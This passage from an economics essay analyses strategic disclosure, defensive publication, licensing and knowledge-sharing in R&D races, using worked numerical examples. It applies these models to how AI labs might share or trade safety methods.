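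In the paper's first example, each firm must pay 35 to continue towards a patent worth 100. The leader has a 60% chance of winning and the laggard 40%, so their expected profits are 25 and 5. Publication cuts the patent's value to 70 and raises the laggard's chance to 45%. The laggard's expected winnings are now only 31.5, less than the 35 it would have to pay, so it quits. The leader is then certain to win the patent worth 70 and makes a profit of 35, which is 10 more than it could expect without publishing.

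In the second example, the laggard has a 20% chance of winning but believes it has 60%. Without publishing, the leader expects a profit of 45. Publishing raises the laggard's true chance to 30% and lowers the patent's value to 85, but it also corrects the laggard's mistake, so the laggard quits and the leader makes 50. Lichtman and colleagues chose these numbers to illustrate the logic, and their formal model shows only that such an outcome can occur for certain values.

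A leader can show the laggard where it stands without publishing. Lichtman and colleagues suggest a private demonstration to rivals, which would be just as persuasive and less likely to harm a later patent. A public announcement would be better only if the leader did not know who its rivals were. Once the laggard has quit, the leader can slow down to a pace that suits its costs. In a race to build a dangerous technology, that could leave more time for safety work, although the model does not require the leader to use it that way.

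A leader that has applied for a patent faces a similar choice about timing. Patent offices in many countries keep applications secret for at least 18 months, but an applicant can announce its application sooner. *Strategic Information Disclosure* (Angenendt, Ganglmair and Oh, 2021) models this decision as a trade-off between the short-run value of secrecy and the chance of deterring a rival's research.

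### Evidence from product announcements

Firms often announce products long before they can sell them. Gill cites a count of 123 important software products announced between 1985 and 1995, of which 60% reached the market at least six months after the announcement. In January 2003 Boeing gave its planned 7E7 airliner an official designation, which it said signalled its commitment to build the aircraft. The 7E7 was due to enter service in 2008. Later releases described the composite materials in its wings and fuselage.

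Firms disclosed early in these cases, but that does not establish that they did it to make rivals quit. An early announcement can also persuade customers to wait for the firm's product. Lichtman and colleagues acknowledge that firms may let employees publish for publicity, or as a form of pay, since publications improve their CVs.

An announcement without technical detail may not deter anyone. Microsoft's competitors complained that it sometimes announced software it had not yet developed. If rivals expect such bluffs, a leader has to support its claim with evidence, and that evidence may reveal its secrets. *The Effects of Disclosure Regulation of an Innovative Firm* (Jansen, 2005) quotes the economist Robert Gertner's view that a firm is unlikely to disclose its low costs if the only proof would reveal technology its rival could copy.

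Jansen's model quantifies this trade-off in a market where two firms choose how much to produce. A firm with a cheap production process wants its rival to know about it, because the rival will then produce less. Suppose the price is 100 minus total output, the rival's unit cost is 40, and the innovator has cut its own from 40 to 20. If the innovator stays silent, the rival thinks there is a 50% chance that it has made the cut, and the innovator earns a profit of about 1,003. If it discloses, it earns 1,111 when the rival can copy nothing and 711 when the rival can copy the whole process. Disclosure and silence are equally profitable when the rival can copy a quarter of the saving.

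### When a leader's success encourages its rivals

A leader's success can also show its rivals that the problem can be solved. Jansen (1999), in *Strategic Information Revelation and Revenue Sharing in an R&D Race*, gives the example of IBM's 1986 superconductivity breakthrough, which set off a race for further advances. This effect matters most for fundamental innovations, where nobody knows at the start how hard the project will be.

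The running example, with its usual cost of 5, shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the laggard doubts that the first stage has a solution and believes that neither firm has found one. Finishing the stage would give it a position worth 59.5. At a success rate of 0.5, its effort is worth about 30 a year if a solution exists, so it gives up once it puts the chance of that below about one in six. Now suppose the leader proves that it has finished the stage. The laggard can then only draw level, which is worth 40.9, but it is certain that a solution exists. Its effort is now worth about 20 a year, four times what it costs, so learning that a solution exists matters much more to the laggard than learning that it is behind.

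Gill's model leaves this effect out because it treats the two firms' results as independent. Jansen's model assumes the other extreme, that the project is equally hard for both firms, so any good news for one is good news for the other. Real projects fall somewhere in between. Publication is more likely to deter rivals who already believe the problem can be solved and doubt only that the leader will finish.

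Keeping quiet does not always prevent a firm from encouraging its rivals. If the firm would willingly publish bad news about the project, its rivals may take silence to mean that the news is good. In Jansen's *Strategic information disclosure and competition for an imperfectly protected innovation*, firms disclose everything when the law protects an innovator's revenue completely or not at all, and conceal some or all of what they know when protection is partial.

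### Could a safety publication signal commitment?

Publication is a credible signal in Gill's model because a firm that has abandoned the project has no reason to publish. Safety research does not fit this assumption well. A lab leaving a race might publish its safety methods because it no longer has a lead to protect and a rival's accident could still harm it. Its researchers might also want the credit. If both labs that are leaving and labs that are staying publish safety work, a rival learns little from a publication about whether the lab is staying.

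A safety paper would be a stronger signal if only a lab that was still investing could have written it. A paper about a method tested on a large unreleased model might qualify, but then the evidence that the model exists would be what deters rivals. What rivals learn from such disclosures of capability is a separate question. The lab could also send the same signal by demonstrating the model privately, without sharing the safety method.

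Suppose a safety publication did convince rivals that the leader was committed. If the method were fully separable from capability, the leader could publish it without the risk that makes it hide a result of 0.9. But the method can still keep a laggard in the race by lowering its costs, as in the running example. In the example with a development cost of 0.6, publication raises the laggard's threshold from 1/3 to 0.5. If the method also cuts the laggard's development cost to 0.53, a saving of about 11%, the threshold falls back to 1/3 and the deterrent effect disappears. With a larger saving, publication keeps some laggards in the race that would otherwise have quit.

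A rival with ample funds would probably read the paper, use whatever was helpful and continue. In Gill's model, funds alone do not change a firm's decision, since a rich firm also quits if it expects to lose money. But investors tend to supply ample funds when they expect the prize to be large compared with the cost of development, and in that case the laggard always invests. With a kept share of 80%, a laggard that pays 0.3 for development expects at least 0.4 back, even with the worst possible result and a leader that is certain to invest.

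Publishing might also make a rival quit by discouraging its investors. If the rival has to keep raising money, investors who think the race is lost could refuse to fund another year of it. A rival that already has the money it needs does not have to convince them.

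## Why the firm behind might publish

A laggard has less of a lead to protect, and when the prize is a patent, it may gain by publishing. An invention can be patented only if it is new and not obvious from what the public already knows (the prior art). Anything a firm publishes becomes part of the prior art, so a laggard that can't win the patent may still be able to stop the leader from winning it by publishing first. This tactic is called defensive publication.

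*Publish or Perish* (Parchomovsky, 2000) describes two firms working on a computer chip. Firm A has a design 10% faster than the best chip available, which is enough to earn a patent. Firm B's design is only 5% faster, which isn't enough. If B publishes its design in time, A's chip is only about 5% faster than what the public already knows, and A may no longer qualify for a patent. B can then keep using its own work without paying A for a licence.

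Publishing also takes less work than patenting. The firm must describe the invention in enough detail for a skilled person to make it, but it can publish before it has a working model, and it can use its own journal if the public has access to it.

### Spoiling the leader's patent

Parchomovsky models the race as a dice game. Each firm pays $1 for a roll that gives it either 1 or 4 units of progress. After seeing both firms' results, it can pay another $1 for a second roll. A patent requires at least 6 units of progress over the prior art, so a firm needs two 4s. The patent is worth $20 to its holder and nothing to the other firm. If a publication blocks the patent, both firms sell the product and earn $8 each.

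The firm behind can block the leader's patent by publishing, but only if it is fairly close to the leader. If the leader finishes on 8, a firm on 5 can block the patent, because the leader's result is then only 3 units better than the prior art. A firm on 2 can't, because the leader's result is still 6 units better.

In one version of the game, the stronger firm rolls a 4 two times in three and the weaker firm one time in two.

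| | Without publication | With publication |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker firm's expected profit | $2.39 | $2.50 |
| Stronger firm's expected profit | $6.11 | $4.16 |
| Chance that either firm gets a patent | 58% | 25% |
| Average research spending by both firms | $3.17 | $3.67 |

At the start, the weaker firm gains little from the option to publish, because its rival can block its patents too. The option is worth more once the firm has fallen behind. Suppose it rolls a 1 and its rival rolls a 4. If it couldn't publish, it would quit, since it could no longer reach 8. If it can publish, it has a one in three chance of reaching 5 while its rival reaches 8, and it would then earn $8 by blocking the patent. A $1 roll therefore returns $2.67 on average. The leader's expected profit from this point falls from $12.33 to $8.33.

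When the laggard publishes, the leader loses more than the laggard gains, so both would do better if the leader paid the laggard to stay quiet. Parchomovsky doubts that leaders would pay, because one payment could attract threats from other firms and the leader couldn't tell which were real. Lichtman and colleagues are less sure that leaders would refuse, because a laggard can bring its finished article to the negotiations and publish it if the talks fail. They accept that the two sides would still have to enforce the deal.

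### Buying time to catch up

A firm might also publish while it still hopes to win the patent. *Disclosure as a Strategy in the Patent Race* (Baker and Mezzetti, 2005) points out that a disclosure extends the race, because any later invention has to be that much better to earn a patent. An earlier working paper, *Disclosure And Investment As Strategies In The Patent Race* (Baker, Lichtman and Mezzetti, 2000), argues that the extra time helps a laggard catch up, and that a leader might also want a longer race because the higher cost could discourage its rivals.

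*Defensive Publications in an R&D Race* (Bar, 2006) studies a race with several stages. Firms publish when they are behind and their rival is close to winning. Publishing sets both firms back and gives the one behind a chance to catch up.

In the running example, suppose a publication adds one stage to each firm's remaining work, and neither firm publishes again. A laggard with two stages left, against the leader's one, has a 25% chance of winning. Publication leaves it with three stages against two and raises its chance to 31%, but also lengthens the race from an average of 1.5 years to 3.1. With a running cost of 5 and a discount rate of 10%, the delay outweighs the better odds, and the value of the laggard's position falls from 14.05 to 9.4.

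The result can reverse if running costs are lower and firms are more patient. The next table uses a running cost of 2 and a discount rate of 2%.

| Stages the firm has left | Stages its rival has left | Value if it stays silent | Value if it publishes | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 21.1 | 23.1 | publish |
| 3 | 1 | 8.4 | 10.4 | publish |
| 3 | 2 | 23.1 | 21.9 | stay silent |
| 1 | 1 | 47.1 | 42.8 | stay silent |
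| 1 | 2 | 70.1 | 58.9 | stay silent |

With these numbers, a laggard publishes only if the leader needs just one more breakthrough, whether the laggard is one stage behind or two. When the leader has two stages left, the laggard has more time to catch up without publishing, and the extra stage from publishing mostly delays the prize. A leader never gains by publishing here, because the extra stage gives its rival another chance.

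Bar finds that firms are more likely to publish when they are more patient or more likely to succeed. Patience matters in the running example too. If the discount rate goes back up to 10% while the running cost stays at 2, publishing lowers the laggard's value from 18.0 to 17.1. A higher success rate makes publishing more attractive because the extra stage takes less time.

### Publishing before the leader files

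For a long time, American patent law made this tactic difficult because it gave a patent to the first inventor, even if someone else applied sooner. Once the leader had conceived an invention, a later publication of it could block the patent only if it appeared more than a year before the leader applied. Lichtman and colleagues conclude that laggards could rarely spoil a leader's patent. The remaining opportunities tended to come when the laggard still had a real chance of winning, so publishing might have spoiled its own patent.

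The America Invents Act of 2011 changed US patent law so that, for applications filed from 16 March 2013, the patent goes to the first inventor to file. A rival can block the patent by publishing at any time before the filing. *Strategic Scientific Disclosure* (Valentine, Zhang and Zheng, 2024) used this change to test whether laggards publish strategically.

The study counted a firm as a laggard in a technology if that technology's share of the firm's patents was in the bottom quarter among firms patenting in it. IBM is a laggard in aircraft by this measure, because aircraft make up 0.004% of its patents, compared with 9.4% of Boeing's. The sample covered publicly traded firms from 2008 to 2015. After the Act, firms published more scientific papers in fields related to their laggard technologies than in fields where they were not behind. The increase was larger where competition was more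 intense and among firms short of money. Patent examiners also rejected more of the applications from laggards' competitors as obvious or not new.

If a technology accounts for a small share of a firm's patents, it probably matters little to the firm, but the firm may not be racing anyone in it. Valentine and colleagues also found that firms filed fewer patents in their laggard technologies after the Act and were more likely to abandon them. A firm that is leaving a technology has less reason to keep its results secret, so some of the extra papers may have come from firms that had stopped trying to catch up. The extra rejections suggest that publication can block patents, but a paper can do that whatever the firm's motive for publishing it.

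### What IBM was doing

The best-known defensive publications came from a firm that was usually ahead. In 1958 IBM launched the *IBM Technical Disclosure Bulletin*, a journal of short descriptions of inventions written with the US Patent Office in mind. Bhaskarabhatla and Pennings counted 119 disclosures in the *Bulletin*'s first year, when IBM filed for patents on 378 inventions (*Defensive Disclosure under Antitrust Enforcement*, 2012). Disclosures peaked at 4,229 in 1990, when IBM patented only one in five of the inventions its researchers reported.

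Baker and colleagues offer IBM as evidence for their theory. Bhaskarabhatla and Pennings instead attribute IBM's bulletin to antitrust law. A legal settlement in 1956 required IBM to license its patents to anyone who asked. This made exclusive rights worth less to IBM, but it still needed to stop other firms from patenting what it used. It disclosed much more after the US government sued it again in 1969, and cut back in the 1990s when the American and European cases were over. IBM also rewarded its researchers for disclosure. They earned three points towards career milestones for a patent, one for a defensive disclosure and none for a scientific paper.

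Bhaskarabhatla and Pennings argue that theories about laggards don't fit these programmes, because large, leading firms ran most of them. This objection is strong but not decisive, since a firm can dominate an industry and still be behind on particular projects. The bulletin's annual totals can't show which projects those were, but the timing of the bulletin's growth and decline fits the antitrust explanation better than a theory about individual races.

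Many other firms use the tactic. Henkel and Pangerl (2008) conducted 56 interviews, many at large German industrial firms, and found that 70% of the companies published defensively, for up to a third of their inventions. In *Looking for Innovation Beyond the Patent System*, Ganglmair and Kann (2025) compared patents with the texts in *Research Disclosure*, a journal in which firms pay to put inventions on record for patent offices. They found that many disclosures came out before anyone had filed the most similar patent, and that some described inventions of high value.

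The journal has allowed anonymous disclosures since at least 1968. An anonymous disclosure can block a patent, but it can't show rivals that a particular firm is committed to the race, so a firm that publishes anonymously is unlikely to be trying to scare them off. Readers also can't tell whether that firm was ahead or behind.

### When the loser benefits too

A firm may even want to help its rival succeed, apart from any wish to block a patent. De Fraja (1993) argues in *Strategic Spillovers in Patent Races* that if the loser also benefits from the winner's discovery, a firm may gain by giving its rival know-how that brings the discovery sooner.

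Suppose the loser in the running example receives L when its rival wins. The leader's next breakthrough ends the race, so the laggard wants that breakthrough sooner only if L is worth more than its current position. With the usual cost and discount rate, this is true once L exceeds about 41.

If the loser's payoff, L, is 50, the laggard's position is worth 47.1. Doubling the leader's speed until the laggard catches up raises that to 48.0. The gain is small because the laggard also gives up some of its chance to win the full prize of 100. If the loser received nothing, the same help would cut the laggard's value from 14.05 to 9.7.

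A safety method that every lab could use might have a high L. A lab that was behind in developing it could then gain by passing its partial results to the lab closest to finishing. But if those results also helped the other lab win the wider AI race, the lab that shared them could easily lose more than it gained.

### From patents to open models

Defensive publication can hold back a leading AI lab only if the lab's advantage depends on getting a patent. If the lab keeps its methods secret and runs its models on its own computers, a rival's paper doesn't stop the lab from using or selling anything. Patents are often weak protection even in other industries. Bhaskarabhatla and Pennings cite surveys from Yale and Carnegie Mellon, published in 1987 and 2000, in which research executives rated patents among the least effective ways to profit from research. These surveys are too old to settle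 how much patents matter to AI labs.

A lagging lab could still use defensive publication to keep a safety method free to use. A rival with a patent on the method could charge the lagging lab a licence fee as high as the full amount the method saves it. If the lagging lab also develops the method and publishes before the rival files, it and every other lab can use the method without a fee. Publishing wouldn't lengthen the main race, because a patent on a safety method doesn't decide who wins.

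Releasing a model's weights, the learned numbers that let others run the model on their own computers, could weaken a leader in another way. Customers who can use a free model may pay less for a better one, which makes the prize smaller. This is only an analogy with defensive publication, since the patent models describe a rule about who may own an invention and do not cover prices.

A smaller prize hurts the laggard too. If an open release cuts the prize in the running example from 100 to 70, the value of the leader's position falls from 59.5 to 39.7 and the laggard's from 14.05 to 7.9. The laggard loses 6.2, about a third of the leader's loss. If it cares only about profit, the release has to earn it more than that elsewhere, for instance by increasing demand for computing services it sells. A company with such a business therefore has a reason to release its model that a company that relies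 on model sales doesn't.

Outside developers may also improve what a firm releases. Valentine and colleagues cite Shen's (2021) study of AI-related patents and publications, which found that firms that publish benefit from others' follow-up innovations. This might help a laggard catch up faster, though the leader can also use the improvements if they are public.

Unlike a defensive publication, an open release doesn't add a stage to the leader's work. The smaller prize might slow the race, because firms work less hard when they have less to gain. But the released weights also give other developers a working model to build on, which could speed them up. Separability is low because any safety training in the model reaches users together with the model's full capability.

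## Sharing for a fee, early and late in the race

In the running example, a leader that gives away its finished first stage loses 18.6, while the laggard gains 26.9. If the laggard pays a fee between those two figures, both firms are better off. Their joint profit rises from 73.6 to 81.8, and the size of the fee affects only how they divide the increase.

The increase comes from the case in which the laggard makes the next breakthrough. Without a deal, that breakthrough merely brings it level, and the two firms then have a race worth 81.8 between them. With a deal, the same breakthrough wins the prize of 100. If the leader makes the next breakthrough, it wins the prize either way. The gain in joint profit is therefore

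2V(1,1) − V(1,0) − V(0,1) = a[W − 2V(1,1)]/(r + 2a)

or about 8.3 here. Two firms racing for a prize cannot expect to earn more than the prize between them, so with fixed effort, a fixed prize and equally efficient firms, the gain is always positive. A deal also pays when the laggard would otherwise quit. At a running cost of 16, a leader on its own expects 56.7, while two level firms together expect 61.8, because the second lab brings the prize forward by enough to cover its costs.

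Unequal costs can prevent a deal. When a cheaper testing method cuts the laggard's running cost from 20 to 5 and so keeps it in the race, the leader loses 15.5 and the laggard gains 14.05, so no fee for the method alone can satisfy both. If the leader sells the method and its first-stage result together, joint profit rises from 75 to 81.8, and any fee between 34.1 and 40.9 is acceptable to both. A leader might therefore refuse to sell a safety method alone but agree to sell it with a result that moves the laggard forward.

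The prospect of a deal also affects how hard firms work before either of them leads. Without licensing, the first breakthrough is worth 30.6 to the firm that makes it. It is worth 35.1 if the firms expect the leader to charge the highest possible fee, but only 26.9 if they expect the lowest. Grossman and Shapiro note that firms may even want to commit in advance not to license, although they doubt that firms could easily do so.

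### Harder competition between level firms

When firms choose their effort, a licence can lower joint profit because it immediately puts them level in the last stage, where they work hardest in Grossman and Shapiro's model. Without the licence, the leader might have finished before its rival caught up, and the firms would have avoided that expensive contest.

Suppose each firm in the running example can double its speed to 1 by paying 32 a year instead of 5. When the firms are level in the last stage, each prefers the higher speed whatever the other does. Its position is worth 42.5 at the higher speed and 40.9 at the lower if its rival is slow, and 32.4 and 28.1 if its rival is fast. Both firms therefore speed up, and their joint profit is 64.8. When one firm leads, neither finds the extra speed worth paying for, and their expected joint profit is 65.8. A licence that brought them level would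 lower their joint profit by about 1, so no fee could make it attractive to both.

In Grossman and Shapiro's simulations, if the laggard would have stayed in the race without a licence, licensing was most likely to raise joint profit when extra speed was expensive, the prize was small, or the firms were impatient. Expensive speed and a small prize both make the firms compete less intensely after the licence, and impatient firms benefit more from finishing sooner. If the laggard would have quit, a licence raised joint profit when the firms were impatient enough to want a second lab. With no discounting, the firms would earn the highest joint profit by running a single lab at its cheapest speed.

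AI labs that expect a very large prize might therefore find it hard to agree on licences for capability research. This is less of a problem for safety know-how that can be shared separately, because a lagging lab that receives it is still a stage behind.

### A smaller reward when both firms reach the market

The running example has a single winner, but in many markets the second firm to finish can also sell a product. Competition between the two may then reduce their combined earnings. *Optimal Sharing Strategies in Dynamic Games of Research and Development* (Erkal and Minehart, 2008) studies a two-stage race of this kind. The first firm to finish earns π₁ a year as the only seller. Once its rival finishes too, each earns π₂ a year. Effort is fixed, and whenever one firm is ahead, it can offer to share one stage of its research with its rival for a fee.

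Because the fee only moves money between them, the firms share whenever doing so raises their joint profit. Suppose the leader has finished both stages and the laggard only one. Until the laggard finishes, the leader earns π₁ and the laggard spends c. If they share, they earn 2π₂ between them at once. They therefore share the second stage if

π₁ < 2π₂ + c

The decision about the first stage depends on what the firms expect to do later. If they will share the second stage as well, neither will ever be the only seller, so the leader has no monopoly to protect. The condition is then π₂ + c > 0, which always holds. If they will not share the second stage, they share the first only if

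β(π₁ + c) + (1 − β)(2π₂ − π₁ + c) > 0, where β = [(a + r)/(2a + r)]²

The first term covers the case in which the laggard finishes first. Sharing then benefits the pair because it brings the monopoly profit forward and saves research costs. The second term covers the case in which the leader finishes first and sharing cuts its monopoly short. The weight β reflects the chance of each case and discounts later profits.

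Suppose a = 0.5, r = 0.2, c = 0.5 and π₂ = 1. The firms share the second stage if monopoly profit is below 2.5. Since β is 0.34, they share the first stage if monopoly profit is below about 5.7. The table gives the change in joint profit from sharing at each point, when the leader is one stage ahead.

| Monopoly profit per year | Change from sharing the first stage | Change from sharing the second stage | What the firms share |
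|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +1.04 | +0.71 | both stages |
| 4 | +0.55 | −2.14 | the first stage only |
| 7 | −0.43 | −6.43 | nothing |

Sharing is easier early in the race because a lead is less secure then. A firm that has finished while its rival has one stage left is certain to be first to market. The leader's chance of finishing first is 75% when it has one stage left and its rival has two, 69% with two stages left against three, and 66% with three against four. When more of the race remains, the leader can expect to lose less monopoly profit by sharing, and the former laggard is more likely to use the result first.

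Erkal and Minehart prove that in races of two or three stages, firms that stop sharing never start again, provided that the gap between them stays the same size and no laggard would quit. Their calculations for races of up to 20 stages also show the expected pattern, but assume that the firms will not share later. Sharing can resume if the gap narrows. In a three-stage race, firms may refuse to share when the leader is two stages ahead, then share once the laggard is only one stage behind.

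The price of know-how can rise even as the joint gain from sharing it falls. With monopoly profit at 2, the joint gain is smaller in the second stage than in the first, but the most the laggard would pay rises from 2.05 to 2.14. This is because the laggard is closer to earning money in the second stage, so it discounts its future profits less.

In the published version of *Optimal Technology Sharing Strategies in Dynamic Games of R&D*, Erkal and Minehart (2014) give the example of General Motors and Toyota, which worked together on fuel cells for more than six years. They stopped in 2006 because they could no longer agree on terms for sharing intellectual property. The split fits the idea that cooperation fails as firms approach the market, but it is weak evidence that an approaching market was the cause. Erkal and Minehart also report that, years after the split, fuel-cell cars were still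 about a decade from full commercial viability.

### Why sharing sometimes starts late

The pattern can reverse when a laggard is close to quitting. In an example with the same speed, running cost and discount rate, a sole seller earns 1.2 a year and each of two sellers earns 0.4. A permanent monopoly is then worth 6, and a market with two sellers is worth 4 to them jointly.

If the leader finishes both stages before the laggard has finished one, the laggard quits, because it would have to pay for two more stages to reach a market where it would earn only 0.4 a year. A laggard with one stage left would carry on. A leader that is one stage ahead therefore has a reason to keep its first-stage result to itself, because it may finish before the laggard makes any progress. The two firms' combined expected payoff is 2.71 if the leader keeps the result and 2.5 if it shares.

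The two rivals refuse to share early, but sometimes the laggard catches up anyway. When one of them then finishes the second stage, the other will not quit, so keeping that stage secret only delays the competition. They agree to share it because doing so raises their joint profit from 3.86 to 4.

This happens only when profits with two sellers are low but still high enough to be worth pursuing for a firm one stage away. The next table keeps monopoly profit at 1.2 and varies what each firm earns when both sell.

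| Profit per firm with two sellers | Change from sharing the first stage | Change from sharing the second stage | What the firms share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.76 | −6.00 | the first stage only |
| 0.4 | −0.21 | +0.14 | the second stage only |
| 1 | +1.04 | +1.86 | both stages |

In the top row, the second firm to finish earns nothing, as in the running example. The firms will never compete as sellers, so they want one of them to reach the market as soon as possible, and they share the first stage. In their conclusion, Erkal and Minehart say that firms may be less willing to share early in winner-take-all industries. But in their detailed results, firms always share the first stage when the second to finish would earn nothing and quit. The reversal occurs in markets in between, where the runner-up can make some money but not much.

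Stronger patents can make sharing more or less likely. Suppose a patent forces the laggard to work around the leader's method, raising the laggard's cost from 0.5 to 1. With π₂ back at 1, the firms share the second stage at any monopoly profit up to 3 instead of 2.5, because the laggard's separate research is more wasteful. If the cost rises above about 1.04, though, a laggard two stages behind a finished leader would quit, and the leader may prefer to wait for that rather than share. An expensive safety requirement could have similar effects if the leader's know-how would spare the laggard the expense.

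Sharing may also start late when the laggard is much worse at the second stage than at the first. A small biotechnology firm, for example, may be good at laboratory research but have to spend a great deal on clinical trials. An early licence would lead the laggard to begin costly second-stage work that the leader might soon make unnecessary.

### Agreeing before anyone is ahead

Firms can also agree to share before they know who will lead. Erkal and Minehart (2007), in an earlier version of *Optimal Sharing Strategies*, describe a research joint venture as such an agreement. Both firms get access to a stage as soon as either completes it, and the contract can set payments that depend on who succeeds.

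In the running example, a joint venture that covers the first stage and keeps both labs open is worth 65.3 to the two firms at the start, compared with 57.8 if they never share. Closing one lab would save its running costs but double the average wait for the first breakthrough, reducing the venture's value to 59.8. If effort is fixed, a plan to license the first result to whichever firm falls behind would also be worth 65.3.

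When firms choose their effort, a joint venture also lets them agree not to overspend in the first stage. Grossman and Shapiro conclude that a venture is better for the firms than licensing whenever they would have licensed. But it shares licensing's weakness of guaranteeing that the firms meet as equals in the last stage. In the example with the option to double speed, the venture is worth 49.8 and unrestricted rivalry 50.7. In Grossman and Shapiro's simulations, ventures lowered joint profit when fixed costs were high or the prize was small, because the laggard would have quit without one.

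These calculations leave out the cost of persuading researchers to disclose what they already know. *Sharing Productive Knowledge in Internally Financed R & D Contests* studies ventures that start with little money and must pay for disclosure out of the proceeds from the eventual innovation. The more of those proceeds a venture promises for disclosure, the less it has left to reward whoever completes the work.

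### Selling an unfinished idea

In Erkal and Minehart's model, a court can see who has completed a stage and can enforce the licence. A half-finished idea is harder to sell. The buyer does not know what the idea is worth before seeing it, and may no longer need to pay afterward. Anton and Yao (2005), in *Markets for Partially Contractible Knowledge*, review two ways a seller without a patent can get paid.

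In the blackmail model, an inventor reveals the whole idea to one of two competing firms for free, then asks for money not to tell the other. Suppose the idea is worth 100 a year to a firm that has it alone, and 40 to each firm if both have it. If the first firm offers much less than 40, the inventor can get more from the second. The first firm therefore pays roughly 40 and keeps the rest. This works even if the inventor has no wealth.

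Alternatively, the seller reveals part of the idea and charges for the rest. To back its claim, it agrees to pay the buyer if the innovation fails. The more money it can put at risk, the less it has to reveal to be believed. A seller with no wealth has to reveal the whole idea, so it earns nothing.

Anton and Yao find that if a patent protects part of the idea, the seller should sell that part first. Selling it puts one buyer ahead of the other, which weakens competition for the remainder. But the proceeds give the seller more money to put at risk in the second sale, and this effect is larger, so the seller earns more than it would by selling both parts together.

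Bhattacharya and Guriev (2006), in *Patents VS Trade Secrets*, model the sale of knowledge in a two-stage race. A research firm has finished the first stage and wants to sell its knowledge to one of two competing developers. In an open sale, it patents the knowledge first, and part of it leaks to both developers through the published description. In a closed sale, it negotiates in private, and only the chosen developer learns anything. The seller might then sell to the other developer too. To prevent this, it takes a stake in the first developer's future revenue.

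The seller's stake has to be large enough to make a second sale unattractive. If telling the other developer would bring the seller a fee of 10 but cut the first developer's revenue by 40, a stake of more than a quarter is enough. Bhattacharya and Guriev find that the open sale is better for society, but that the research firm and its customer choose the closed sale when the knowledge is more valuable and a patent would leak enough of it. They do not count what the excluded developer could have done with the leaked knowledge.

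Buyers may also seek some control over the seller before there is anything to sell. *Knowledge disclosure, patents and optimal organization of research and development* (Bhattacharya and Guriev, 2004) traces this to the seller's incentive to create knowledge and its lack of money when it bargains. In a related model, *Control Rights Over Intellectual Property* (Bhattacharya and Guriev, 2013) treats the buyer's control as an advance ban on some of the financial contracts the inventor could otherwise make partway through.

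### What AI labs could charge for safety

Some safety know-how is fairly easy to price. If a lab has a cheaper way to run a test that its rival already runs, the rival can compare its testing bills before and after, and pay a share of the saving. A fixed payment would work better than a charge per test, which would give the rival a reason to test less.

A method that prevents accidents is much harder to price, because it succeeds when nothing happens. Suppose a lab has a 2% chance of a serious accident each year and a new method halves it. The method raises the lab's chance of going five years without an accident from 90% to 95%. A contract that pays the seller if there is no accident would therefore pay out nearly as often for a useless method as for a good one. This undermines the approach of having sellers put their own money at risk, even for labs with plenty of money.

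Blackmail would fail for a different reason. In that model, the first buyer pays because it would lose customers if its competitor learned the idea. But a lab loses little when its rivals learn a method that makes every lab safer without making any of them more capable. It may even prefer that they learn it, so threatening to tell them would give the seller no leverage. A closed sale with a revenue stake could still work commercially, but it would give the seller a financial reason to keep the method from every other lab.

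A third party could help value a safety method. Anton and Yao suggest that an intermediary such as a venture capitalist can judge an idea and has less reason than a buyer to steal it. A public AI safety institute might play the same role by testing a method in confidence and reporting how well it works. The test would not show whether the buyer later uses the method properly, and a fee gives the seller little reason to check.

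### Exchange instead of payment

Labs could avoid setting a price by exchanging safety know-how instead of selling it. Each lab would still have to judge whether what it receives is worth having, and could send less in return if the material was poor. Competition law may limit what the labs can agree to. A lab could also share know-how in return for promises of restraint, which would work differently from a trade in methods.

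An exchange depends on future dealings, which stop when the race ends. Suppose two labs are level in the last stage of the running example, which lasts a year on average. Each receives methods that save it 10 a year and spends g a year preparing its own methods for the other lab. A lab that stops contributing keeps receiving until the other notices, which takes a year on average. Contributing is worth (10 − g)/1.1 and freeloading is worth 10/2.1, so the exchange survives only if g is below 4.8.

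If the labs expect the race to last another ten years, they can sustain the exchange for any g up to 8.3. Quick detection helps even more, raising the limit in the last stage from 4.8 to 9.2 if each lab notices a breach within a month. This favours exchanging things that the recipient can check at once, such as test software, over general assurances about how a model was trained. It also gives labs a reason to start exchanging early, when they still have more to gain from each other.

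Exchange works best when each lab has something the other needs. The leader in capability may not lead in safety, so a laggard could have as much to offer. If it does not, the laggard would have to make up the difference, perhaps with computing power or help with testing. With more than two labs, a common pool would make it easier to match what one lab can offer with what another needs, but would also let a lab draw on everyone else's work while contributing little. The pool could admit only labs that contribute, but this would exclude a struggling laggard, and an accident there might harm all of them.

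## Sharing safety know-how because accidents harm everyone

A lab that would suffer from a rival's accident may gain by giving the rival safety know-how for free. Suppose the leader in the running example loses 18.6 by sharing, as much as it would lose by handing over its finished first stage, and sharing cuts the chance of an accident at the laggard from 10% to 2%. The leader gains from sharing only if it would lose more than 18.6/0.08, or about 232, from an accident, which is over twice the prize.

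The answer changes a great deal with what the leader has to give up.

| What the leader shares | Cost to the leader | Chance of an accident at the laggard | Accident loss above which the gift pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| a safety method together with its finished first stage | 18.6 | falls from 10% to 2% | 232 |
| a safety method that also doubles the laggard's first-stage speed | 5.8 | falls from 10% to 2% | 73 |
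| a safety method that changes neither the laggard's speed nor its decision to stay | 0 | falls from 10% to 2% | any loss |
| a cheaper safety method that keeps the laggard from quitting | 15.5 | rises from 0% to 2% | never pays |

In the last row the gift creates the danger, because a laggard that has left the race cannot have an accident in it.

This calculation treats the loss as a fixed sum, but a firm that cares only about profit can lose no more than it has. Fudenberg and Koh also count only lost profits in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. The leader's position in the running example is worth 59.5, so it could lose 232 only if it also had a large business outside the race. If an accident would wipe out that business too, the leader has a 90% chance of keeping both the business and a position worth 59.5 without the gift. With the gift, it has a 98% chance of keeping both, but the position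 is worth 40.9. The gift is profitable if the other business is worth more than about 168. A government, or a lab that cares about the public, might count a much larger loss.

The calculation also leaves out time. Suppose the leader's own work is safe, but the laggard has accidents at a rate of h a year while it stays in the race, and any accident leaves both firms with nothing. Then

V(1,1) = (aW − c)/(r + 2a + h) and V(1,0) = (aW + aV(1,1) − c)/(r + 2a + h)

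If h is 0.1, the leader's position is worth 53.1. A fully separable method that cuts h to 0.02 raises it to 58.1, so the leader gains 5.0 by giving the method away, even if it has no other business to protect. It still gains if the method also shortens the laggard's first stage from the usual average of 24 months, as long as the average stays at or above 13 months.

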